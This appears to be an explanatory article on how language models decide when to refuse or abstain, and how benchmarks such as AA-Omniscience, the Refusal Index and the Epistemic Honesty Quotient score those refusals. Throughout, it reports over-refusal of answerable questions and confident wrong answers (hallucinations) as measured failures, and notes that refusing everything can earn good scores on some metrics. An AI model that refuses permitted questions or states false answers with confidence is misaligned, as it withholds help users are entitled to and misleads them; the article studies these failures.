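# Calibrating refusals in language models, alone, with retrieval and in multi-agent systems

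## What a refusal is and when it is the right response

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. It will usually answer a question even if it didn't learn the relevant facts in training, and its wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations, read as fluently as its right ones. A refusal is any response that declines to give what the user asked for, whatever the reason. Both "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" are refusals.

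A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence, or because the question has no answer. It makes a safety refusal when it declines because an answer could cause harm or break a policy. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), uses "abstention" for both. It also treats refusal as a matter of degree, since a model can decline to answer and then offer a guess in the same reply.

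### Three grounds for refusing

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for refusing into three grounds: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values.

A model may be unable to answer because of a flaw in the query. For example, "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete if the user hasn't named any symptoms, and more knowledge would not help the model answer it. Ambiguous questions and questions about the distant future also belong in this category.

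The question "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" is clear and has an answer, but a model may not know it. Schlingensief was a German film and theatre director, and he is obscure enough that a model may have learned little about him.

A model may decline a request because it conflicts with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door". The request is clear, and the model may well know how to answer it. The survey's version of this category is broader than safety and includes requests that treat the model as a person, such as by asking it to promise to keep a secret.

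The survey also puts the scheme into symbols. For a question *x* and a draft answer *y*, let *a*(*x*) be how answerable the question is, *c*(*x*, *y*) the model's confidence in the draft, and *h* the fit of question and draft with human values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree of refusal *r* is then

- 1 (full refusal) if any of the three is 0;
- 0 (full answer) if all three are 1;
- *M*(*a*, *c*, *h*) otherwise, where *M* is a rule that the system's designer picks.

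One failed ground is therefore enough for a refusal, and high confidence does not justify answering a harmful request. Answerability depends only on the question, so a system can check it before writing anything, whereas it needs an answer before it can judge its confidence in that answer. *M* is the hard part because the formula does not specify how much doubt is too much.

The grounds for refusal overlap somewhat inside a model. Itai and colleagues built pairs of questions that differ only in the feature that calls for refusal ("When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" against the same question about "the 2006 film"), and measured how a model's internal activity differed between the two. This gave them one "direction" per ground, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity as it answered. Subtracting the human-values direction also weakened refusals based on missing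 knowledge. In one case, a model that had failed to recall a film character named Susie Trenton then invented an actress for the part. The overlap is modest, with a similarity of 0.19 between the knowledge and values directions, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. The experiments covered only two small models, with three to four billion parameters, but they give some reason to expect that adjusting one kind of refusal will affect another.

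### Three meanings of "should refuse"

Itai and colleagues illustrate the limits of a model's knowledge with the question "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" The novel does not exist, so no amount of training data would let a model name its author, and by the survey's definitions the fault would lie at least partly with the query. It is easy to mistake a problem with the query for a gap in the model's knowledge, because "the model should refuse this" can mean any of three things, which need separate tests.

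**Nobody can answer.** Some questions break a formal rule, such as a request to divide by zero or to invert a matrix that has no inverse. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) treats these as a separate class because the rules alone establish that no answer exists. Other questions are about things nobody knows, such as the survey's example of what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Both kinds are unanswerable for every model.

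**This model does not know.** *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formal definition, in which a fact that humans know is unknown to a particular model if, for every phrasing of the question, the model's probability of answering correctly stays below a small cut-off. The survey has a separate category for facts that a model gets right under one wording and misses under another. No experimenter can try every phrasing, so in practice researchers sample. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, drew repeated answers to each question and labelled it "should refuse" if the model tended to get it wrong. Because the label depends on the model as well as the question, it can change when the model does.

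**The supplied documents do not support an answer.** Many systems give the model text to answer from. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the text sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer does not have to be true, so a document that gives the wrong date is still sufficient for a question about the date.

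The tests can give different results for the same question, such as "When did the 2022 Winter Olympics end?", which comes from Zhou and colleagues. Many people know the answer (20 February), so a refusal is wrong under the nobody-can-answer test. Suppose a model has the date in memory, but the search step returns a passage about the monobob, a one-person bobsleigh event that debuted at those Games. The model should answer under the model-knowledge test but refuse under the document test, because the passage doesn't give the closing date. If instead the model never learned the date but the passage describes the closing ceremony and gives its date, those two results are reversed.

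This affects how to read almost any result about refusals. Zhou and colleagues count "I don't know" in the monobob case as a mistake. The same reply would seem to be justified under *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from documents and has a category of justified refusal for information missing from the text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) pools 20 datasets that include false premises, underspecified questions and questions with unknown answers. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses factual questions with one verified answer each, so only the model's own ignorance can justify declining. A model could behave consistently and still do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

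The right test depends on what the system is for. Joren and colleagues think a model should ideally answer whenever the documents and its memory together suffice, which suits general questions. They found that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time even when the documents were insufficient, so requiring sufficient documents would have ruled out many correct answers. A bank or a hospital might accept that loss because it needs to be able to cite the source of an answer. None of the three tests covers safety, so a model may still need to decline a request that passes all of them.

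### The table of outcomes

Once somebody has decided which requests the system should refuse, every response falls into one of six cells.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | Success | Plain error | Over-refusal |
| **Should refuse** | Over-answering | Over-answering | Proper refusal |

Over-refusal is refusing a request that the system should have answered, and over-answering is answering one that it should have refused. Reducing one tends to increase the other. A system can eliminate over-answering by refusing everything, or over-refusal by answering everything. Evidence that a method "improves refusal" must therefore cover both requests that should be answered and requests that should be refused. The next section explains how to score these results.

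The odd cell holds correct answers to questions that the system should have refused. Wen and colleagues leave it out, so their table has five outcomes, and this is right for questions that nobody can answer. Zhou and colleagues keep it, since a model that usually gets a question wrong will sometimes get it right. Under the document test, many answers can fall in this cell, as the 35–62% figure shows. People disagree about whether to fault the system for those answers, because they disagree about what its users should be able to expect. When a request is harmful, a correct answer is worse than an incorrect one, because accurate instructions would help a burglar more than garbled ones.

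The table also has no column for a hedged reply. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this omission is a problem, because a wrong answer does less damage when the model marks it as uncertain, and a right answer marked this way remains mostly useful. Most experiments on refusal still force each reply into one of the three columns.

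### Calibration and discrimination

To answer when it would be right and refuse when it would be wrong, a system needs a way to predict which of its answers will be correct. Usually it uses a confidence score, which can come from any source, and refuses when the score falls below a threshold. A score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) expresses perfect calibration as Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*, where *C* is the confidence and *Z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Discrimination is the ability to give wrong answers lower scores than right ones.

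Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and both get the same six right and the same four wrong. The first model reports 60% confidence on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, since six of its ten answers are right, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to refuse, because any threshold either lets all ten answers through or blocks them all. The second model reports 99% on the six it gets right and 90% on the four it gets wrong. The 90% is far too high, since none of those four answers is correct, but a threshold of 95% lets the six right answers through and replaces the four wrong ones with refusals, which is the best possible result.

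Refusing the right questions therefore depends first on discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration lets the designer interpret a threshold. For instance, if confidence is calibrated, answers just above 80% will be wrong about one time in five. This is useful mostly once the model ranks its answers reasonably well.

Real models sit between the two extremes, and a model with a mediocre ranking has to withhold many right answers to avoid wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with its discrimination set at a level typical of published results on factual questions. To bring the error rate among its answers down to 5% by refusing, the model had to give up 52% of its right answers. They also conjecture that models may never separate their truths from their errors cleanly, but this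 is much less certain than the arithmetic. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports the problem in observed data, with datasets on which an AI system's confidence looks much the same for its right and its wrong predictions.

### A shop assistant, with documents and with helpers

Imagine an online shop that uses an LLM to answer customers' questions. A customer writes, "I opened the headphones I bought three weeks ago. Can I still get a refund?" The simplest assistant answers from memory. Its training text may have included the shop's returns page from two years ago, when the limit was 30 days, so the model says yes with high confidence. The shop has since cut the limit for opened electronics to 14 days, so the customer will not get the refund. By the model-knowledge test, the model should have refused because its answer is wrong, but its high confidence gives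 no sign of that.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to prevent this. A RAG pipeline searches a collection of documents, here the shop's current help pages, for passages that match the customer's question, and adds the best few to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from that input, although it retains what it learned in training. If the search finds the 14-day rule, the assistant can say no and point to the page. If it finds a page on how to post a parcel, the text is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer, so the assistant must either refuse or fall back on the 30-day rule from training. The search may also return both the old page and the new one. The document test makes sense for a refund because the customer needs the rule that the shop will honour today.

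A multi-agent system divides work among several models, or several copies of one model with different instructions and tools. Commonly, a coordinator assigns parts of the task to sub-agents, which carry them out and report back. Wen and colleagues also describe systems in which a second model checks the first one's draft and can block it, and others in which a group of models decides together whether to refuse. Suppose the headphones came from an outside seller who trades through the shop's site. The coordinator can't access that seller's terms, so it passes the question to a sub-agent that can. The sub-agent finds nothing and replies "no refund rule found". This refusal goes to the coordinator, and the customer never sees it. The coordinator may then decline the request or pass it to a human clerk, a step known as escalation. It may also wrongly take the lack of a rule to mean that refunds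 are unrestricted, and tell the customer that the refund is fine.

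## How to measure whether refusals fall on the right questions

Suppose the online shop tests two models on the same 100 factual questions, each with one verified answer, and each model refuses 30. The refusal rate is 30% for both, even if one model refused mostly questions it would have got wrong and the other refused at random. To tell them apart, the shop can ask each model the questions it refused again and instruct it to answer.

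Say the first model gives 50 right answers and 20 wrong answers, refuses 30 questions, and gets 6 of those 30 right when it has to answer. Together, the two runs give a two-by-two table of whether the model refused and whether its answer was right.

| | Right when it answers | Wrong when it answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answered at first** | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| **Refused at first** | 6 | 24 | 30 |
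| **Total** | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The model would get 56 questions right if it never refused. A model with the same knowledge that refused 30 questions at random would lose about 17 of those right answers and avoid about 13 wrong ones, leaving it with 39 right and 31 wrong.

A refusal rate is also easy to change. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tested four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. For five models, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates was on average about as large as the mean rate. A model's refusal rate can change that much without the model getting better at choosing which questions to refuse.

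The table gives two measures, refusal precision and refusal recall. Refusal precision is the share of refusals that fall on questions the model would have got wrong, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Refusal recall is the share of would-be errors that the model refused, here 24 of 44, or 55%. Both need to be compared with random refusal, which has a precision equal to the model's overall error rate (44% here) and a recall equal to the refusal rate (30%). On a hard test where a model would get 95% of the questions wrong, refusing at random can therefore reach 95% precision.

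### Scores from a single run

Most published scores use only the counts from the first run. Let *c* be the share of all questions that the model gets right and *r* the share it refuses. In the example, *c* = 0.50 and *r* = 0.30.

Accuracy among attempted answers is *c*/(1 − *r*), or 50 of 70, which is 71%. It tells a user how far to trust an answer once there is one, but a model can push it towards 100% by answering only the few questions it is surest of. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, therefore combines it with *c* in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two:

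F = 2*c*/(2 − *r*) = 1.00/1.70 = 0.59

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model that answers very few questions scores badly. However, one more answer raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, which is 29% in the example. A model can therefore raise its score by guessing on some questions that it will probably get wrong.

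Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, subtract the wrong answers instead. Their benchmark sorts responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*), this time as counts, and its index is

100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The example model scores +30. Refusals and partial answers add nothing to the score, and a total of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. The penalty's size also implies a confidence level below which a model should refuse, which the next section covers.

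The benchmark's second measure is the hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, in the example. The denominator counts every response that was not correct, refusals included. The name is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is 20 of 70, or 29%. A model that refuses everything has a hallucination rate of zero.

None of these single-run scores can separate the 24 refusals that prevented a wrong answer from the 6 that lost a right one.

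### What AA-Omniscience shows about current models

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models get no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

Models ranked differently on accuracy and hallucination rate at the launch in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, shared the top accuracy at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Their net scores still work out close together, at about −10 and −6. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point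 out that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The best accuracy was 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first, and 67% by September, when its *AA-Omniscience* page showed a different leader on each measure. In October the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the new set.

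| | Version 1, September 2026 | Version 1.1, launched October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| **Highest net score** | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |
| **Highest accuracy** | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |
| **Lowest hallucination rate** | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The two columns are not on the same scale. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions changed, although Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

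Among the leaders in version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right with a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong, which leaves only 10% for refusals and partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore close to 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and refuses or partly answers the other 36%. Gemini 4 Carbon would be safer for somebody who can't check the answers, though somebody who can might prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it gets more of them right.

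A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of either knowledge or judgement. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, reached a rate of 1% by declining or only partly answering nearly every question it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon is a far stronger model, but since its net score is outside the top three, it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. The company's overall Intelligence Index now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a separate 5%, so a model that refused every question would get nothing for accuracy and the full 5% for not hallucinating.

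These standings also don't measure how good the refusals are. Gemini 4 Carbon could have correctly answered very few of the questions it declined, or quite a lot, and finding out would require a second run in which it has to answer them.

### The accuracy-refusal curve

Another method is to gradually raise one model's refusal rate and plot the share of all questions it gets right against that rate. For the example model, the curve starts at 56%, when it never refuses, and ends at zero, when it always does. Random refusals give a straight line between those two points. Perfect refusals would keep the curve flat at 56% until the model had refused all 44 questions it would get wrong, after which the curve would fall.

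At a refusal rate of 30%, the straight line is at 39% and the perfect curve is at 56%. The example model's curve is at 50%, about two-thirds of the way from the line to the perfect curve. The further a model's curve rises above the line, the better its refusals fall on the right questions.

### Deriving the Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* measures whether refusals fall on the right questions with a single number, the Refusal Index. For each question, a model has some probability of refusing and some probability of being wrong. The index is Spearman's correlation between the two across questions, which compares only their rankings. It is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The index therefore measures discrimination, and refusing more often across the board does not raise it.

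A single run shows whether the model refused a question, but not how likely it was to refuse. The method can still estimate the correlation in five steps.

1. Run the questions with permission to refuse, and mark each response as right, wrong or refused.
2. Run the refused questions again with a prompt that forbids refusing. The two passes give the four counts in the table: *n*₁₁ = 24 (refused, wrong), *n*₁₀ = 6 (refused, right), *n*₀₁ = 20 (answered, wrong) and *n*₀₀ = 50 (answered, right).
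3. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, *Z*ᴿ for the model's leaning towards refusal and *Z*ᵂ for its leaning towards error. Each follows a standard bell curve, and their correlation is ρ. The model refuses when *Z*ᴿ is above one cut-off and errs when *Z*ᵂ is above another. The observed rates fix the cut-offs at Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.30) = 0.52 and Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.44) = 0.15, where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the bell curve that has the stated proportion below it.
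4. Find the ρ that makes the four counts most likely, by maximising the sum of *n*ₐᵦ log *p*ₐᵦ(ρ) over the four cells, where *p*ₐᵦ(ρ) is the probability of a cell given ρ. With ρ = 0 the model would refuse and be wrong on 0.30 × 0.44 of the questions, or about 13 of them. The actual number is 24, and ρ has to be about 0.71 to produce it.
5. Convert ρ to Spearman's correlation with the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which gives 0.69.

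The third step uses a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how two quantities vary together without fixing the distribution of either one, so the real refusal probabilities don't have to follow a bell curve. The paper's formal definition is confusing because it counts a refusal as an incorrect output, which would create some correlation from the start. The estimate avoids this by scoring each refused question on the forced answer.

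The table below compares the example on every measure with the random refuser and with the same model given a more cautious prompt. The last column assumes that the prompt doubles the refusals to 60 and leaves ρ at 0.71.

| | Example model | Random refusals | More cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right / wrong / refused** | 50 / 20 / 30 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 34 / 6 / 60 |
| **Refusal precision** | 80% | 44% | 63% |
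| **Refusal recall** | 55% | 30% | 86% |
| **Accuracy among attempted** | 71% | 56% | 85% |
| **F-score** | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| **Net score** | +30 | +8 | +28 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| **Refusal Index** | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The model ranks the questions the same way in both columns, but the cautious prompt cuts the hallucination rate from 40% to 9% and lowers the F-score almost to that of the random refuser. The prompt therefore looks like a big improvement by the first measure and a big loss by the second.

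### How well the index holds up

The Refusal Index would be useful only if it stays stable when a prompt changes the refusal rate. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tested this on SimpleQA and reports results for five models. The standard deviation across the four prompts, divided by the mean, averaged 0.09 for the index, 0.19 for accuracy among attempted answers and 0.22 for the F-score. The index was least stable for Google's small Gemma-3-12B, at 0.23. That model's overall index of 0.25 also lies outside the paper's own 95% interval for it (−0.07 to 0.19), so the estimate is probably unreliable.

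This stability is also the best evidence for the copula. The paper finds that the Gaussian version fits better on average than three alternatives. But once the refusal rate and the error rate are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number left, and ρ can always match it. Testing the Gaussian assumption therefore requires several tables from the same model. Different values of ρ across those tables would show that the assumption is wrong, but for four of the five models the values were roughly the same.

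The paper also tested the index, which needs at most two answers per question, against a method that asks each question 100 times and takes the share of non-refusals as a measure of confidence. Across models, the Refusal Index had a correlation of 0.85 with how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, higher than any other metric the paper compared.

The full tests cover 16 models and five datasets: SimpleQA, a set of 2,000 questions generated from Wikipedia, and three sets that also give the model a text that may be incomplete or misleading. The index drops when the supplied text lacks the answer. These are some of the SimpleQA results.

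| Model | Right, of all questions | Refused | Accuracy among attempted | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 20% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 16% | 50% | 32% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 59% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.12 |

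Accuracy explains only about 24% of the variation in the index between models. GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its refusals matched the questions it couldn't answer much less closely. Claude 3.5 Haiku has one of the two best index scores in the study, yet it answered only one question in fifty correctly. Few people would want to use a model like that for factual questions, so the index is only meaningful alongside an accuracy figure.

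The paper found no strong link with model size either, and reports that model family was the strongest predictor. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen models (except Qwen3-235B) did better than their accuracy would predict, and all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. This pattern is plausible because models from one company share much of their training. However, four of these five families contributed only two models each, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the family ranking is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

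The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently across settings than the F-score does. The paper ranked the models in eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and four other benchmarks) and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings gave 0.25. The F-score reached 0.90 and the Refusal Index only 0.47. The paper attributes this to the F-score mostly following accuracy, which ranks models in much the same order everywhere. After the paper statistically removes the effects of accuracy and refusal rate, the index has the highest agreement, 0.49 against 0.39 for the F-score. That explanation is fair, but the index leads only when both effects are removed. With only accuracy removed, accuracy among attempted answers has higher agreement than the index (0.63 against 0.50), and with only refusal rate removed, the F-score does (0.48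 against 0.35). A ranking of models by Refusal Index on one benchmark is therefore likely to change on another.

The method has other limits. The model must be able to follow both the instruction to refuse when unsure and the instruction to answer regardless. If the model never refuses, the index can't be estimated, and the published code returns zero. The index needs about 25% more questions than the F-score for an equally steady estimate. It applies only to short factual questions with one right answer, so safety refusals and tasks made up of many actions need other metrics.

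### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put hedged replies in a separate category in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. Their three-part Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) uses four labels: abstention, hedged answer, unqualified right answer and unqualified wrong answer.

- EHQ₁ is the share of responses that are abstentions or hedges.
- EHQ₂ is 1 minus the share that are unqualified wrong answers.
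- EHQ₃ is 1 minus the calibration error of the unqualified answers. To get the error, they group answers into ten bands by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps by band size.

The total is 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃. The paper presents these weights as a judgement, based on the view that an unqualified wrong answer is the worst outcome. In the running example, EHQ₁ would be 0.30 and EHQ₂ would be 0.80, but EHQ₃ can't be calculated because the example has no confidence figures. EHQ₂ always exceeds EHQ₁ by the share of unqualified right answers, which is 0.50 here.

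EHQ₁ falls with every right answer, so maximising it makes more sense on questions that a model should mostly be unable to answer than on ordinary ones. Şenol and colleagues built a test set of 3,000 such questions for it, with 750 each on invented people and places, events after the model's training ended, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant value blacked out. On these, 14 models scored from 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet). GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest restraint and the second-best calibration, so it answered nearly everything but gave a fairly useful signal of which answers to check.

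Scores on the first three kinds of question were strongly correlated with each other (0.82 to 0.95) but had almost no correlation with scores on the blacked-out documents. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on documents. The estimates are rough because they come from only 14 models, but they fit the earlier distinction between what a model doesn't know and what a text doesn't support, and they are a reason to test the two separately.

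The EHQ's main weakness is that it hardly checks for over-refusal. A model that refused every question would get full marks on EHQ₁ and EHQ₂, and would lack a total only because it had no EHQ₃. Şenol and colleagues did run a check on the document questions by putting the missing value back. In 95.8% of the pairs, models abstained when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was present. The other three kinds of question have no such check, so a high score on them could come from good judgement or from a habit of refusing. The study also excluded responses that used extended reasoning, although people usually run the strongest current models with it.

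### Detecting a refusal, and what mistakes do to the scores

All of these numbers depend on a person or program deciding which responses are refusals. The simplest way is to search for set words. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tells the model to write "UNANSWERED" inside an answer tag when it is unsure, and a program searches for that exact string. Models don't always follow this instruction, so a second model, GPT-4o mini, labels the remaining responses correct, incorrect or not attempted.

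Such a judging model can recognise refusals in any wording, but it needs rules for borderline cases, and these differ between benchmarks. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and a reply of "25" counts as partially correct. The SimpleQA-style judge has no such label, and classes as "not attempted" both refusals and incomplete answers that don't contradict the truth. A model that gives vague answers will therefore seem to refuse more under the SimpleQA-style rule.

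The Refusal Index has a similar problem in its second pass. If a model still refuses when told to answer, the method counts the response as wrong. This raises the model's index, because the model appears to have refused questions it would have got wrong. According to the paper, most models rarely keep refusing in this way.

Errors in detecting refusals can shift a model's scores. Suppose the program misses 5 of the 30 refusals in the running example and marks them as wrong answers, and the model would have got 1 of those 5 right. The counts become 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 refused. The hallucination rate rises from 40% to 50%, the net score falls from 30 to 25, recall drops from 55% to 44%, and the Refusal Index falls from 0.69 to about 0.63. Refusal precision stays at 80% despite the errors.

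Real error rates can be larger than that. Şenol and colleagues label responses with a program that applies fixed rules. After the study, they had two people label a sample of 560 responses without seeing the program's labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two people agreed at 0.91, but the program agreed with the final human labels at only 0.41. It was particularly bad at spotting hedged answers. On the simpler question of whether the model had held back at all, agreement was 0.67. On average, the program underestimated EHQ₁ by 0.14 and EHQ₂ by 0.15.

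The program also understated restraint less for Claude models than for the others, by 0.12 on EHQ₁, which widened Claude's lead. With the human labels, the same four Claude models still held the top four places in the sample, and no model moved more than three ranks. The broad ranking therefore seems reliable, but a gap of 0.1 between models from different companies may come from the program's errors rather than a difference between the models.

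Benchmark operators sometimes replace the judging model, which can change the scores. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human graders among the four models they tried. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched from a later Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall index, but that figure combines the effects on several benchmarks, so AA-Omniscience scores could have shifted by more or less. This uncertainty applies to any comparison of version 1 scores from before and after the switch.

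Sometimes the responses themselves are faulty. A provider cut off a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers mid-sentence without reporting an error, and the rules classified the fragments as flat assertions. The model could rank anywhere from sixth to last of 15 depending on how Şenol and colleagues treated those fragments, so they left it out of the ranking.

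## Reading a model's confidence and choosing a threshold

A system that refuses when its confidence is low needs a score for each answer and a threshold. Five kinds of score are common.

| Signal | What the system computes | Access it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Token probabilities** | Average probability of the words in the answer | The probabilities behind the output | Almost none |
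| **Stated confidence** | A number the model writes next to its answer | Text only | A few words of output |
| **Agreement** | How often repeated answers match | Text only | One full answer per repeat |
| **Semantic entropy** | How widely repeated answers spread over different meanings | Text only, in its simplest form | Several answers, plus comparisons between them |
| **Probe** | Output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | The model's internals | Little per question, but labelled examples to train it |

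### Token probabilities and stated confidence

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. *CalibraRL* (2026), a training method for models that answer from documents, averages these probabilities over the answer:

*c* = (1/*T*) Σ π(*o*ₜ | *x*, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the input, *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model assigned to token *o*ₜ, given the input and the tokens before it. The score needs no extra prompts or samples, but many commercial services don't release these probabilities.

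The average token probability also measures confidence in the wording as much as in the fact. Suppose a model answers "The film came out in 2006" in six tokens, and assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token except the year, which gets 0.30. The average is 0.88, even though the model gave a low probability to the year, the only part that matters.

A system can get stated confidence from any model by asking for it. In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter test precise arithmetic, and a quarter test recall of particular words from well-known books. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave the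 probability that its answer was right as a whole number from 0 to 100.

The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875 on average. The score is "proper", meaning a model gets its best expected result by stating its true chance of being right.

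| | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 83% |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 77% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost always stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and its confidence had little to do with whether it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when it stated higher confidence. The human baseline is one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question, so the models' lead of 0.002 over that baseline is not meaningful.

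ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning both improve calibration. The support for this is mixed, since GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano both beat the full GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. There is also something odd about the unknowable questions. The better models stated 25% on them but were right well over a quarter of the time. The paper calls this underconfidence, but it may also be that the answer options gave something away.

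The benchmark counts a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals came from the word-recall questions, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The benchmark therefore scores a model that refuses on policy grounds as if it were unsure of the answer.

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good refusals either, because it mixes calibration with discrimination. Of the two earlier models that each got six of ten questions right, the one that always stated 60% has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.32), but its confidence was useless for deciding when to refuse. The other stated 99% on its right answers and 90% on its wrong ones, which allowed perfect refusals.

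### Asking more than once

A system can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. According to *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, earlier studies found that this share tracks accuracy much better than stated confidence does, at least in larger models. The paper also tried three ways of estimating confidence on one model, Qwen3-32B. Their results differed, and only the method that used repeated samples showed that the model was overconfident.

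Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Agreement between samples is also misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time. The shop assistant that learned the old 30-day refund limit will probably repeat it in all ten answers.

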